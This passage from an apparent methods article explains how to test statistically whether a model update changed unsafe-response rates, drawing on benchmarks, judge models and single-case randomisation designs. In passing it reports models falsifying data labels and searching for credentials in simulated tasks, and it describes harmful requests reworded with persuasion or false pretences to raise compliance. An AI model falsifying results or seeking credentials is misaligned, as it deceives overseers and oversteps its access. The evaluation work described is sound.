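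Mandujano Reyes simulated tests made up of groups of related questions. Ignoring the grouping made the standard error of a model's score too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the size of the groups and how alike their questions were. Miller had found factors of up to three on real benchmarks, where each group contained questions about the same passage or translations of the same problem.

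Rewording can also change the behaviour a lot, and a paraphrase is then much more informative than a repeat. Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles. The most effective style raised the share of requests that GPT-5.5 fulfilled from 17 to 26 per cent, and the share that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled from 13 to 92 per cent. Some of these styles used persuasion or false pretences, so they were not neutral paraphrases.

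Neutral changes of wording usually have a smaller effect. When Messing gave models general-knowledge questions with four sets of instructions, average accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a single letter, and many responses ran on until the system cut them off. Scoring those as wrong would have made wording the largest source of error in the analysis. So a developer who rewords prompts should check that every version still gets responses the grader can score.

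### A shared judge

A single language model, called the judge, often grades every response in a safety test. Any peculiarity in its standards affects all the grades, so adding more prompts or runs will not average it out.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much benchmark results depend on the judge's instructions alone. Claude Sonnet 4-6 graded the same responses from six models under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 varied by 24.2 percentage points, from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, while the rate for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 points. Grades for requests involving copyright were by far the most sensitive to the instructions. Zhang had no human labels to compare with the judge's grades, so the experiment can't show which instructions were best.

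If the same judge grades both phases with the same instructions, much of this error should cancel, because a judge that is too strict in one phase is also too strict in the other. Zhang's figures show it does not cancel completely. DeepSeek V3 was rated less safe than GLM-5 under all 12 sets of judge instructions, but the gap varied from 5 to 15 percentage points. GLM-5 was rated up to 7.2 points less safe than Claude Sonnet 4-6 under some instructions and up to 1.8 points safer under others. More of the error should cancel between two versions of the same model, because they probably write more alike than models from different companies do, but an update that changes the style of refusals could still make the judge's error differ between versions.

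Messing estimated how much a shared judge adds to the total uncertainty by having three judges grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44 per cent of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17 per cent. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than Messing's corrected ones. The correction also covers the wording of instructions, and it is meant for conclusions about a model's score under any reasonable judge. A before-and-after comparison with one judge needs a smaller correction, because the judge's overall strictness affects both scores equally.

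Messing found that the effect of wording common to all judges contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, while differences in how particular judges responded to particular wordings contributed a further 12 per cent. Zhang's main experiment had a single judge, so it could not separate these two effects. The smaller figure therefore does not necessarily contradict Zhang.

Having the same judge grade the same responses again adds little information. Latif and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 grade a set of saved responses five times, and it gave the same verdict every time in 98.7 per cent of cases. A consistent judge can still disagree with other judges about what counts as unsafe. In a separate check, three judges graded a shared set of responses, and Claude Haiku marked 23 per cent of them unsafe, a GPT model 16 per cent and Claude Opus 11 per cent. Using several judges is more informative.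 In Messing's projections, three judges with three wordings each cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost.

### A shared server session or batch

A model's responses to the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, the setting that should make them identical. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order gives a slightly different total. This occasionally changes which word is most probable, and the rest of the response then follows from the new word. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different responses. With software that made the calculation independent of the batch, all 1,000 responses were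 identical.

Latif and colleagues showed how much this can matter for a safety comparison. They ran VibeThinker-3B and three versions of it with extra safety training on 200 harmful prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the whole evaluation with the same recorded settings. The table gives the number of unsafe responses. For the second evaluation, each verdict is the majority of five gradings.

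| Version | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14 | 20 |
| ES training | 25 | 25 |
| ESPG training | 11 | 18 |
| GRPO training | 20 | 11 |

The GRPO-trained version was less safe than the original in the first evaluation and the safest of the four in the second. At most one response in 100 was identical in the two evaluations. When Latif and colleagues later collected eight responses per prompt at a higher temperature, the original model and the GRPO version had nearly the same unsafe rates, 15.4 and 15.2 per cent.

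These results show that a single evaluation at temperature zero is one random draw, much like a run at a higher temperature. They are not evidence that responses in the same session share an error. If something about the second session had made all responses less safe, all four counts should have risen, but two rose, one fell and one stayed the same.

Runs can still share an error, for example if a server loads a compressed copy of the model one day and the full copy the next. If the developer ran all of phase A in one session and all of phase B in another, the analysis of run totals could not detect this error. Suppose the average total varies between sessions with a standard deviation of two unsafe responses. The standard error of the difference between the phases is then 2.9 instead of 0.82, and t falls from 5.8 to 1.6. More repeats in the same two sessions wouldn't help. The developer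 would have to spread each phase over several sessions, or run both versions in every session.

### Drift over time

Conditions can also change gradually, for example when a provider adjusts its servers over several days. This produces autocorrelation, which misleads human readers and weakens the test on run totals.

In a long series where neighbouring runs have a correlation of r and the correlation fades steadily with distance, n runs carry about as much information as n × (1 − r)/(1 + r) independent runs. Correcting for this multiplies the t-value from the run totals by the square root of (1 − r)/(1 + r).

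| Correlation between neighbouring runs | Independent runs that eight are worth | t from the run totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The result remains strong with a correlation of 0.3, but most of the evidence would disappear with a correlation of 0.75, the average that the survey of single-case studies found in simple phase designs. With sixteen independent runs, a t-value of 2.2 would just be significant at the 5 per cent level. But if each phase provides little more information than a single independent run, the usual threshold no longer applies, because there is almost no data for estimating the normal variation. The formula is also only approximate for a series as short as eight runs.

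The invented data show no sign of such drift. The correlation between neighbouring runs is about −0.65 in phase A and −0.55 in phase B, because high and low counts tend to alternate. But an estimate from eight runs can easily be wrong by 0.5 or more. A developer who controls the weights, the servers and the judge has better reason to assume that runs are independent. An outsider testing a model through a provider lacks that control, and eight runs per phase are too few to establish independence.

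## Why a significance test can miss a real change

Allowing for clustering reduces false alarms, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. In one version of the invented data, the rise was confined to five of the 100 prompts. If many developers ran this comparison, each with a different 100 prompts of the same kind, the paired test would be significant for only about 57 per cent of them. The rest would find no significant difference, even though the model had become less safe.

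### Too few prompts

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real change that a test would detect with a given power, usually 80 per cent. At the customary threshold it is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the real change has to be another 0.84 beyond that for four estimates in five to get there. In a paired comparison, it is

2.8 × √[(V + W/m) / n]

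where n is the number of prompts and m the number of runs per phase. V is the variance, between prompts, of the real change in each prompt's unsafe rate. W is the random variation of single responses, added over the two phases. In the five-prompt example, V is 0.043 and W, estimated from the run totals, is 0.054.

| Prompts | Runs per phase | Responses per phase | Minimum detectable effect, in percentage points |
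|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 5.9 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.8 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 3.7 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 3.1 |

Extra runs reduce only W/m, so no number of runs on 100 prompts would give the developer 80 per cent power to detect a rise of 4.75 points. Spreading the same 800 responses over 400 prompts would achieve that power. If the update had instead affected all prompts about equally, V would be small and extra runs would keep increasing power for longer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an example of Evan Miller's in which more responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 per cent.

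Repeats are also the right remedy when the question is about a single prompt. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands a model recommends, estimates that five repeats give 15 to 19 per cent power to detect even a large effect. Reaching 80 per cent power would take 15 to 25 repeats in one of its data sets. It takes fewer repeats to tell whether a prompt usually gets a safe answer. Larsen found that one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of twenty on 92.5 per cent of prompts, and that three responses were enough to reach 95 per cent.

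A small pilot study can underestimate how much results depend on the random seed. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reread their own notes, running five models from each seed. Differences between seeds seemed to account for 2 per cent of the variance with three seeds, but 69 per cent with nine. At 69 per cent, five runs from one seed were equivalent to only 1.33 independent runs. The team regraded one of its own results as underpowered.

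Plotting the runs doesn't get around the shortage of prompts, because the graph, like a test on the run totals, describes only these 100.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose a single run of 100 independent prompts gives no unsafe responses before an update and five after it. The usual test for such small counts is Fisher's exact test. The analyst takes the total of five as given and calculates how often chance would put all of them in the later phase:

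(100/200) × (99/199) × (98/198) × (97/197) × (96/196) = 0.030

The two-sided test also counts the equally likely result in which all five unsafe responses fall in the earlier phase, so the p-value is 0.059, just short of significance. A developer who had declared beforehand that only a rise mattered could have used the one-sided value of 0.030. The two-sided result is significant only if there are at least six unsafe responses in the later phase and none in the earlier one. If the true rate had risen from zero to 5 per cent, that would happen only 38 per cent of the time.

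Smaller rates need far more data. For 80 per cent power, the number of independent responses per phase is

2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to a model that responds unsafely 1 per cent of the time and another that does so half as often. Telling them apart takes 4,670 responses from each. At that size the developer would expect about 47 unsafe responses from one and 23 from the other, and the comparison rests on those 70 events.

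Public test sets are much smaller. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench, with 520 harmful prompts, has 23 per cent power for this comparison, and HarmBench, with 400, has 19 per cent. None of the eight sets Kaur examined reaches 80 per cent, though four have adequate power when the rate falls from 8 to 4 per cent. The simulations treat the prompts as independent, so the real power is probably lower.

Misbehaviour flags halved in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for GPT-6 Astra, and there were enough flags to make chance a poor explanation. If the models behaved alike and the flags were independent, each of the 107 flags would be equally likely to belong to either model, and the two counts would typically differ by about √107, or 10. They actually differ by 39.

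A visual analyst would struggle to see a change in rates like Kaur's. Dividing 4,670 responses per phase into runs of 100 gives about 47 points in each phase, nearly all of them 0, 1 or 2. The expected non-overlap of all pairs is about 0.64, just short of a moderate effect. The graph would look like noise, even though the test would detect this change four times in five.

A change is much easier to see on a graph when the behaviour was completely absent before. If eight baseline runs contain no unsafe responses and each of the next eight contains five, the jump is obvious, but a test on those run totals would detect it too. Fisher's test failed in the earlier example because each phase had only one run, and a graph with two points would have been no more convincing.

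### One failure, or none

If one of the five unsafe responses gives real help with building a weapon and a reviewer confirms the transcript, the developer knows that the model can do this, whatever the p-value. Kaur treats whether a behaviour exists as a separate question from how often it occurs. Reproducing a failure settles whether the behaviour exists, which a test that finds no failures cannot do.

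The transcript doesn't show that the update caused the behaviour. If the old version gave such help 1 per cent of the time, there was still a 37 per cent chance that 100 independent prompts would produce no example of it. The developer should act on the failure either way, but going back to the old version might not remove the hazard.

Apollo Research, a safety testing company, found a behaviour that a smaller test would probably have missed. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo had run GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times, which was enough to detect the behaviour because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, there would have been an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsified labels.

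A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent responses are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n.

| Safe responses without a failure | Highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
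| 20,000 | 0.015% |

Eight clean runs of the same 100 prompts don't count as 800 independent responses here. Whether one counts prompts or responses also matters for failures. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response, with five responses sampled per prompt. These figures don't give the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

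The limit also applies only to prompts like those tested. OpenAI found that Astra never attacked decoy systems planted in a hacking test, but cautioned that this "does not establish" that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. When Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages, the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the messages. The benchmarks may still be close to what attackers send, since ordinary messages are only part of what a model receives.

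Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. With 520 prompts and a choice between unsafe rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, a clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1. Kaur concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct for the first pair of rates but easy to misread, because a single failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1. A developer would expect five failures at 1 per cent and two or three at 0.5 per cent.

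### Many behaviours at once

The paired test on the invented data gave a p-value of 0.025 when the rise was confined to five prompts. That would no longer be enough to show a change if unsafe responses were one of ten behaviours the developer tested after the update. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent threshold have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.005, so a p-value of 0.025 would not be significant.

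The correction cuts the test's power to detect the rise in the invented data from about 57 per cent to 25 per cent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports a similar loss. With 100 paired observations, correcting for every possible pair of models raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Lowering it to 0.28 again would take nearly three times as much data.

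Some researchers therefore leave their tests uncorrected. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) does not correct its comparisons of six individual models, on the grounds that they were exploratory and that it tested its main hypothesis only once, on all the models together. The pooled test had power above 99 per cent, while the tests on individual models had between 42 and 80 per cent. Leaving those comparisons uncorrected is reasonable in a paper about models in general, but a developer who will delay a release over any one significant result needs to control false alarms.

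Looking through ten graphs for change is also multiple testing, without any correction. A careful rater with a 5 per cent false alarm rate per graph has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, the same as the ten tests. A rater with a 20 per cent rate has an 89 per cent chance.

A developer can often avoid the choice by testing in two stages. The first stage tests all ten behaviours at the ordinary 5 per cent threshold, and the second retests any significant ones on new prompts at the same threshold. An unchanged behaviour would be significant in both stages only 0.25 per cent of the time, so the chance of a false alarm among the ten is about 2.5 per cent. The second stage needs enough prompts for high power, but only for the few behaviours that reach it.

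### Changes hidden in an overall score

Combining all behaviours into one score avoids multiple testing but can hide a change in one of them. Suppose a test has 100 prompts for each of ten behaviours, and 10 per cent of the responses for each behaviour are unsafe. An update doubles the unsafe rate for one behaviour and leaves the others unchanged. The total number of unsafe responses rises from 100 to 110 in 1,000, which gives a p-value of 0.47. Testing that behaviour separately gives a p-value of 0.046, which is significant alone but not after correction for ten tests.

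An overall result can hide even more when changes go in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags than its predecessor overall, but more for searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics problems became much safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

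Changes on individual prompts can also cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a version of it stored with less precise numbers to save memory. In 145 of them the two versions had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. These were tests of ability, but the number of unsafe responses could likewise stay the same while the prompts that produce them change.

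A graph of overall totals would miss all of this too. Separate graphs for each behaviour would show that one had risen while another fell, which a single test on the total would not. Separate tests would also show this, and it is easier to correct for multiple comparisons with tests than with graphs.

### What "not significant" leaves open

In tests with images, OpenAI found Astra less safe than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, and wrote that the regression "is not statistically significant". A reader can't tell from that phrase alone whether the test ruled out a serious decline or was too small to detect one.

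A confidence interval gives the range of changes compatible with the data. The unpaired test on the invented data, corrected for clustering, had a p-value of 0.27. Its 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 3.7 percentage points to a rise of 13.2, so the data are compatible with an unsafe rate that has more than doubled.

The choice of interval matters when the behaviour is rare. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated several intervals and found the textbook formula among the least accurate for small samples and rates close to 0 or 1. For no unsafe responses in 100, that formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the rate is known exactly. Wilson's method, one of the more accurate methods, gives an upper limit of 3.7 per cent. For the change from 0 to 5 in 100, an interval based on Wilson's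 method runs from a rise of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 11.2. This interval excludes zero even though Fisher's test was not significant, which is a good reason not to treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.059 as opposite findings.

A test can miss a real change that is smaller than its minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference it can reliably detect. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) tested whether removing ambiguities from an AI system's stored memories changed a measure of drift between models. The difference was 0.009 and not significant, but the minimum detectable effect was about 0.033. Detecting a difference of 0.009 would have taken 10 to 15 times as many observations, so the paper treats the result as equally compatible with a small effect and with none.

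To show that a model has not changed by much, a developer needs an equivalence test. The developer sets a margin, such as 2 percentage points, then tests whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall larger than that. This requires the whole 90 per cent confidence interval to lie inside the margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a margin stated in advance.

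Singh also calculates how many test items such a claim needs:

[(1.645 + 0.842) × √d / margin]²

where d is the share of items on which the two versions differ. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, d is typically 0.14, so a margin of 2 points takes 2,164 items and a margin of 1 point takes four times as many. These numbers are too low for the stated power of 80 per cent. With no real difference, an equivalence test that must rule out both a rise and a fall would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time, and it would need about 3,000 items to reach 80. The formula is correct for ruling out a change in one direction, which is often all a developer needs, since nobody minds if the update made the model safer.

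The choice of margin depends on the behaviour. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the gaps it describes as important are 30 to 48 points wide. A 5-point change might be tolerable for brusque replies, but not for help with weapons. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. For the invented data, with the rise confined to five prompts, that margin would be 8.2 points, and readers could decide whether it was acceptable.

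A visual judgement of "no change" can miss a real change, just as a non-significant test can, and it comes without an interval. The conservative dual-criteria method, for example, misses most changes of one standard deviation, which in the invented data would be a rise of 1.6 unsafe responses per hundred.

### The cost of each error

The 5 per cent threshold is a convention that suits some decisions badly. Suppose that 20 of a developer's next 100 updates will raise the unsafe rate by 4.75 points and the other 80 will leave it unchanged. The developer uses the paired test on 100 prompts, with eight runs per phase, and tests only for a rise. The table shows the expected number of each type of error at three thresholds, and a weighted total that counts a false alarm as one and a missed hazard as either one or ten.

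| Threshold | Harmful updates missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5 | 0.8 | 12 | 116 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 16 | 18 | 36 |

The customary threshold is the best of the three if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. If a miss is ten times as harmful, a threshold of 20 per cent nearly halves the total harm. The ratio could be much higher than ten if a false alarm means only an extra day of testing and a miss would let a hazard reach millions of users.

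Kaur uses the same reasoning to set how much evidence a clean result must provide. Someone who starts with even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should require a result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts without a failure when the choice is between an unsafe rate of 1 per cent and one of 0.5 per cent, and about 92,000 when it is between 0.01 and 0.005 per cent. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

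A developer who is worried about missing a hazard may check the graph after a non-significant test result and report a change anyway if the graph looks bad. This catches more real changes but also adds false alarms. If the test has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and the rater has one of 20 per cent, reporting a change whenever either indicates one gives a combined rate of between 20 and 25 per cent, while the published threshold is still 5 per cent. The rate also depends on who is looking, since an engineer who is eager to release the update may not check the graph at all.

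A 20 per cent threshold, chosen before the runs begin, gives about the same number of false alarms, and readers can see how lenient the test was. The developer can also decide beforehand how to respond, for example by retesting on 500 new prompts before release if the p-value is below 0.20.

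## Randomised run orders and tests designed for a single subject

The p-value of 0.00005 for the invented run totals depends on the assumption that the sixteen runs were independent. A person who sees a clear jump on the graph relies on much the same assumption. If the developer randomises the order of the runs, instead of testing all of the old version first, the graph is easier to trust and the developer can use a test that doesn't require independence.

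### The randomisation test

*Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* (Tanious and Onghena, 2019) describes the procedure for patients, and it works the same way for a language model. The developer first fixes the number of runs, the significance threshold and the measure of change, here the mean count under the new version minus the mean count under the old one. The developer then lists every acceptable order of runs, draws one at random and carries out the runs in that order.

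The developer leaves the sixteen counts in place, relabels them A or B according to each order on the list, and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of orders, including the one actually used, that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

This works because the labels don't affect the counts if the update made no difference. Every order had the same chance of being drawn, so the observed difference then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ranking among the top 5 per cent. This holds even if the counts drift, cluster or follow a lopsided distribution.

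Suppose the developer had interleaved the sixteen runs at random, eight of each version, and had obtained the same counts from each. The two versions can be ordered in 16!/(8! × 8!) = 12,870 ways. The new version's counts total 130, the highest total that any eight of the sixteen counts can give (19, 18, 17, 16, 16, 15, 15 and 14), so no other order gives a larger difference. One other order gives the same difference, because each version produced a count of 14 and those two runs can swap labels. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/12,870, or about 0.0002.

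The test can use measures of change other than a difference in means. *The conditional power of randomization tests for single-case effect sizes* (Michiels, Heyvaert and Onghena, 2017) also uses the non-overlap of all pairs. In the invented data, this measure gives the same p-value as the difference in means, because the same two orders are the only ones that reach 0.99. A developer who expects a delayed effect could leave out the first few runs after each switch. As with the visual criteria, the developer has to make these choices before collecting the data.

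A small p-value here supports only a narrow conclusion, which *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* (2023) describes as a tentative causal inference and not an inference about a population. The developer randomised the runs but did not choose the prompts at random, so the result covers only these 100 prompts. Random ordering also can't correct for a judge that is stricter with one version, because the judge is stricter wherever that version appears in the order.

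### The smallest p-value a design allows

The p-value from a randomisation test cannot be lower than one divided by the number of possible orders. The table shows this limit for several ways of arranging sixteen runs. In designs with phases, each phase has at least three runs.

| What the developer draws by lot | Possible orders | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the switch always comes after run 8 | 1 | 1 |
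| The moment of a single switch from A to B | 11 | 0.09 |
| The moment of a single switch, and which version goes first | 22 | 0.045 |
| The three switches of an ABAB design | 35 | 0.029 |
| The order within each of eight pairs, one run of each version per pair | 256 | 0.004 |
| Eight runs of each version, no more than two in a row | 1,296 | 0.0008 |
| Eight runs of each version in any order | 12,870 | 0.00008 |

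In 1975, the psychologist Eugene Edgington proposed choosing the moment of a single switch at random. In the invented data, the switch after run 8 gives a difference of 4.75, the largest among the eleven possible switch points, and placing the switch one run later gives the next largest, 4.54. The p-value is therefore 1/11, or 0.09, and it would be no lower if the counts had jumped to 80. With a single switch, the developer would need at least 25 runs to reach a p-value of 0.05.

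Michiels and Onghena (2018), in *Randomized single-case AB phase designs*, showed that the randomisation test controls the false alarm rate when the data contain an unexpected trend, but they concluded that it has enough power only for large effects in long series. For small effects or short series, they recommended ABAB or multiple baseline designs.

Levin, Ferron and Gafurov (2023), in *Improved Randomization Tests for a Class of Single-Case Intervention Designs*, found that also randomising which phase comes first markedly increases power. Starting with the treatment is often impractical with patients, but a developer can just as easily load the new version first. Randomising the starting phase doubles the number of possible orders, so the p-value for the invented data would be 1/22, or 0.045, which is just significant.

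Researchers sometimes run a test that cannot give a significant result, whatever the data. Tanious and Onghena reanalyse a trial in which a woman took either a hormone supplement or a placebo in each of six menstrual cycles, never the same one more than twice in a row. The design allowed only 14 orders, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The actual p-value was 0.79, and her mood was slightly better on the placebo.

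With more measurements, the ABAB design has more possible orders and can give a smaller p-value. Another example from Tanious and Onghena has 24 daily scores from a woman with a brain injury, whose therapists alternated between standard therapy and a new programme. With at least three days per phase there are 455 possible orders, and the observed one gave the largest effect, so p = 1/455, or 0.002. Tanious and Onghena chose the set of orders themselves for the demonstration, so the p-value only illustrates the arithmetic. The woman's average score rose from 30 to 64 when the programme began, fell only to 54 when it stopped, and rose to 86 when it resumed. A visual analyst would hesitate over that weak reversal, which the p-value does not show, so a graph and a test can still disagree.

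The test must compare the result only with run orders that the random draw could have produced. If loading a version takes an hour, a developer may prefer to do the runs in four blocks of four, with two blocks for each version. Only six orders are then possible, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.17. It would be wrong to use all 12,870 orders that are possible when runs are assigned individually. Eight blocks of two runs give 70 orders and a smallest possible p-value of 0.014.

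A draw from all 12,870 orders also has a 1 in 6,435 chance of producing eight runs of one version followed by eight of the other. A developer who would reject such an order should exclude it from the list before drawing rather than redraw after seeing it.

### If nobody drew lots

In the invented data as originally described, the developer planned from the start to install the update after run 8. Only one order was possible, so the randomisation test has no other orders to compare it with. The developer could still split the sixteen counts into two groups of eight in all 12,870 ways and report a p-value of 0.0002. That would be an ordinary permutation test, which assumes that the counts were equally likely to come in any order if the update had no effect. Only the developer's knowledge of the system can justify that assumption, because the design did not randomise the order.

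When the assumption is wrong, false alarms can be common. Vroegindeweij, Nijhof and colleagues simulated series of 30 to 120 points with different amounts of autocorrelation in *The Permutation Distancing Test for dependent single-case observational AB-phase design data* (2023). The ordinary permutation test gave false alarms in up to 22 per cent of series with no effect. The randomisation test with a random switch kept false alarms below 5 per cent, but it had adequate power only with 120 points and little autocorrelation.

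They propose a compromise for series in which nobody randomised the switch. The analyst keeps every second point, or every third, and so on, until neighbouring points no longer show significant autocorrelation, and then shuffles the remaining points. The analyst repeats this from each possible starting point to use all the data. In the simulations, this distancing test kept the false alarm rate to at most 5 to 7 per cent and had much more power than the randomisation test in short series.

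The worked example is a teenager with chronic fatigue who filled in a weekly questionnaire 37 times before and during online therapy. The three methods lead to different conclusions about whether the therapy helped.

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | below 0.001 |
| Distancing test, using every third week | 0.026 |
| Randomisation test | 0.194 |

The first result is not credible because the autocorrelation was 0.72. The randomisation test may have missed a real improvement, since its power is at most about 50 per cent with 30 points. The distancing test's result is also doubtful, because the test is unreliable when the data have a trend. The team judged that this series had none, but the teenager's fatigue score fell from 46 to 24 over the last eight weeks. In a series of sixteen runs, keeping every third point would leave five or six, too few to show whether any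 autocorrelation remained.

### What interleaving does for the eye

Interleaving also helps protect a person reading the graph from being misled by autocorrelation, because a chance disturbance lasting several runs is spread over both versions. The table shows the typical chance gap between the two versions' averages over sixteen runs, where 1 is the gap expected from independent runs with the same overall spread. These values apply when the correlation between runs fades steadily as the runs get further apart.

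| Correlation between neighbouring runs | One switch after run 8 | Any order of eight and eight | Random order within pairs | Strict alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Strong autocorrelation makes chance gaps 76 per cent larger with one switch but halves them with random pairs. In a random pair, the neighbouring runs share most of the disturbance, and the shared part cancels when the analyst compares them. With random pairs, a person who judges by comparing averages would therefore raise fewer false alarms and see small real changes more clearly.

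In published studies, the average autocorrelation was 0.75 in simple phase designs but about zero in alternating designs. Interleaving may partly explain this difference, but researchers may also use the two designs for different kinds of behaviour.

Analysts usually graph an alternating design as two lines, one for each condition, instead of one line with a break in the middle. If the server drifts, both lines move together and the distance between them stays about the same. The reader doesn't have to project a baseline forward, which is the hardest part of reading an AB graph.

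Strict alternation (ABABAB and so on) reduces chance gaps the most. But if the provider's system happens to send alternate jobs to two different machines, any difference between the machines will look like a difference between the versions. Strict alternation also allows only two orders, even if a coin decides which version goes first, so a randomisation test is useless. Randomising the order within each pair keeps most of the reduction in chance gaps and allows 256 orders, which makes it the best choice for most comparisons of two versions.

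Single-case researchers have often resisted randomisation because they want to look at the data before deciding when to change conditions. Weaver and Lloyd, in *Randomization Tests for Single Case Designs with Rapidly Alternating Conditions*, point out that this objection doesn't apply to designs that alternate conditions rapidly, because researchers using them don't wait for behaviour to settle.

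### When a developer can and cannot interleave

Interleaving requires both versions to be available at once and each run to have no effect on the next. A developer who has kept the old weights and starts every prompt in a fresh conversation meets both conditions. An outsider can run the comparison only while the provider offers both versions. Once the old version is gone, the outsider has an AB series in which the provider chose when to switch versions.

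An agent that keeps notes fails the second condition unless the developer restores the same saved notes before every run. Restoring them makes interleaving possible, but the test then measures only the immediate effect of the update and misses any harm that builds up as notes accumulate.

Guo and Liang (2026), in *Experimental Design When N Equals One*, work out how often to switch when effects carry over. They assume that the outcome of each run depends on the version used in that run and in the K − 1 runs before it:

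outcome = baseline + β₁ × (version now) + β₂ × (version one run ago) + … + βₖ × (version K − 1 runs ago) + random error

The version is coded 0 for old and 1 for new, and each β is the effect of having used the new version a given number of runs ago. The best run order depends on which effect the developer wants to estimate. Among designs that switch versions at random, choosing the version for each run by an independent coin toss is best for estimating a single β, or for guarding against the worst case when several effects are of interest. Longer blocks are better for estimating the sum of all the βs, which is the effect users would experience after a permanent update. If the experiment switches at regular intervals, the best block length is about K − 1 + √(K − 1) runs. For an agent whose notes matter for five runs (K = 5), that is 4 + 2 = 6 runs per block.

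If the versions switch rapidly, the agent almost never spends five runs in a row under the new one, so the developer must combine separate estimates, each with its own error, to estimate the accumulated effect. Very long blocks leave too few switches. The formula was derived for long experiments with independent errors and additive effects, and the developer has to know or guess K. Sixteen runs would contain fewer than three blocks of six, so a developer who expects carryover needs a much longer experiment.

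For changes that cannot be undone, the developer can use a multiple baseline design and choose the starting dates at random. Tanious and Onghena illustrate this with five patients who received video therapy for eating disorders, each starting on a different random day between the 15th and the 36th. There are 3,160,080 ways to assign the days, too many to check conveniently, so the analysts compared the observed result with a random sample of them and obtained a p-value of 0.002. With one model, the developer could start three fine-tunes, each for a different unsafe behaviour, at three different moments out of the eleven available in sixteen runs. That gives 11 × 10 × 9 = 990 possible assignments and a smallest possible p-value of 0.001, compared with 0.09 for a single fine-tune.

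### Giving the eye a p-value

Random ordering also allows masked visual analysis, which tests a person's reading of a graph by asking them to infer the hidden conditions from the data. *Masked Visual Analysis* (Byun, Hitchcock and Ferron, 2017) explains the method for speech therapists and applies it to a treatment for people who mispronounce "r" sounds. The masked reader can also make decisions during the study, such as when to extend a phase, without being influenced by hopes for the treatment.

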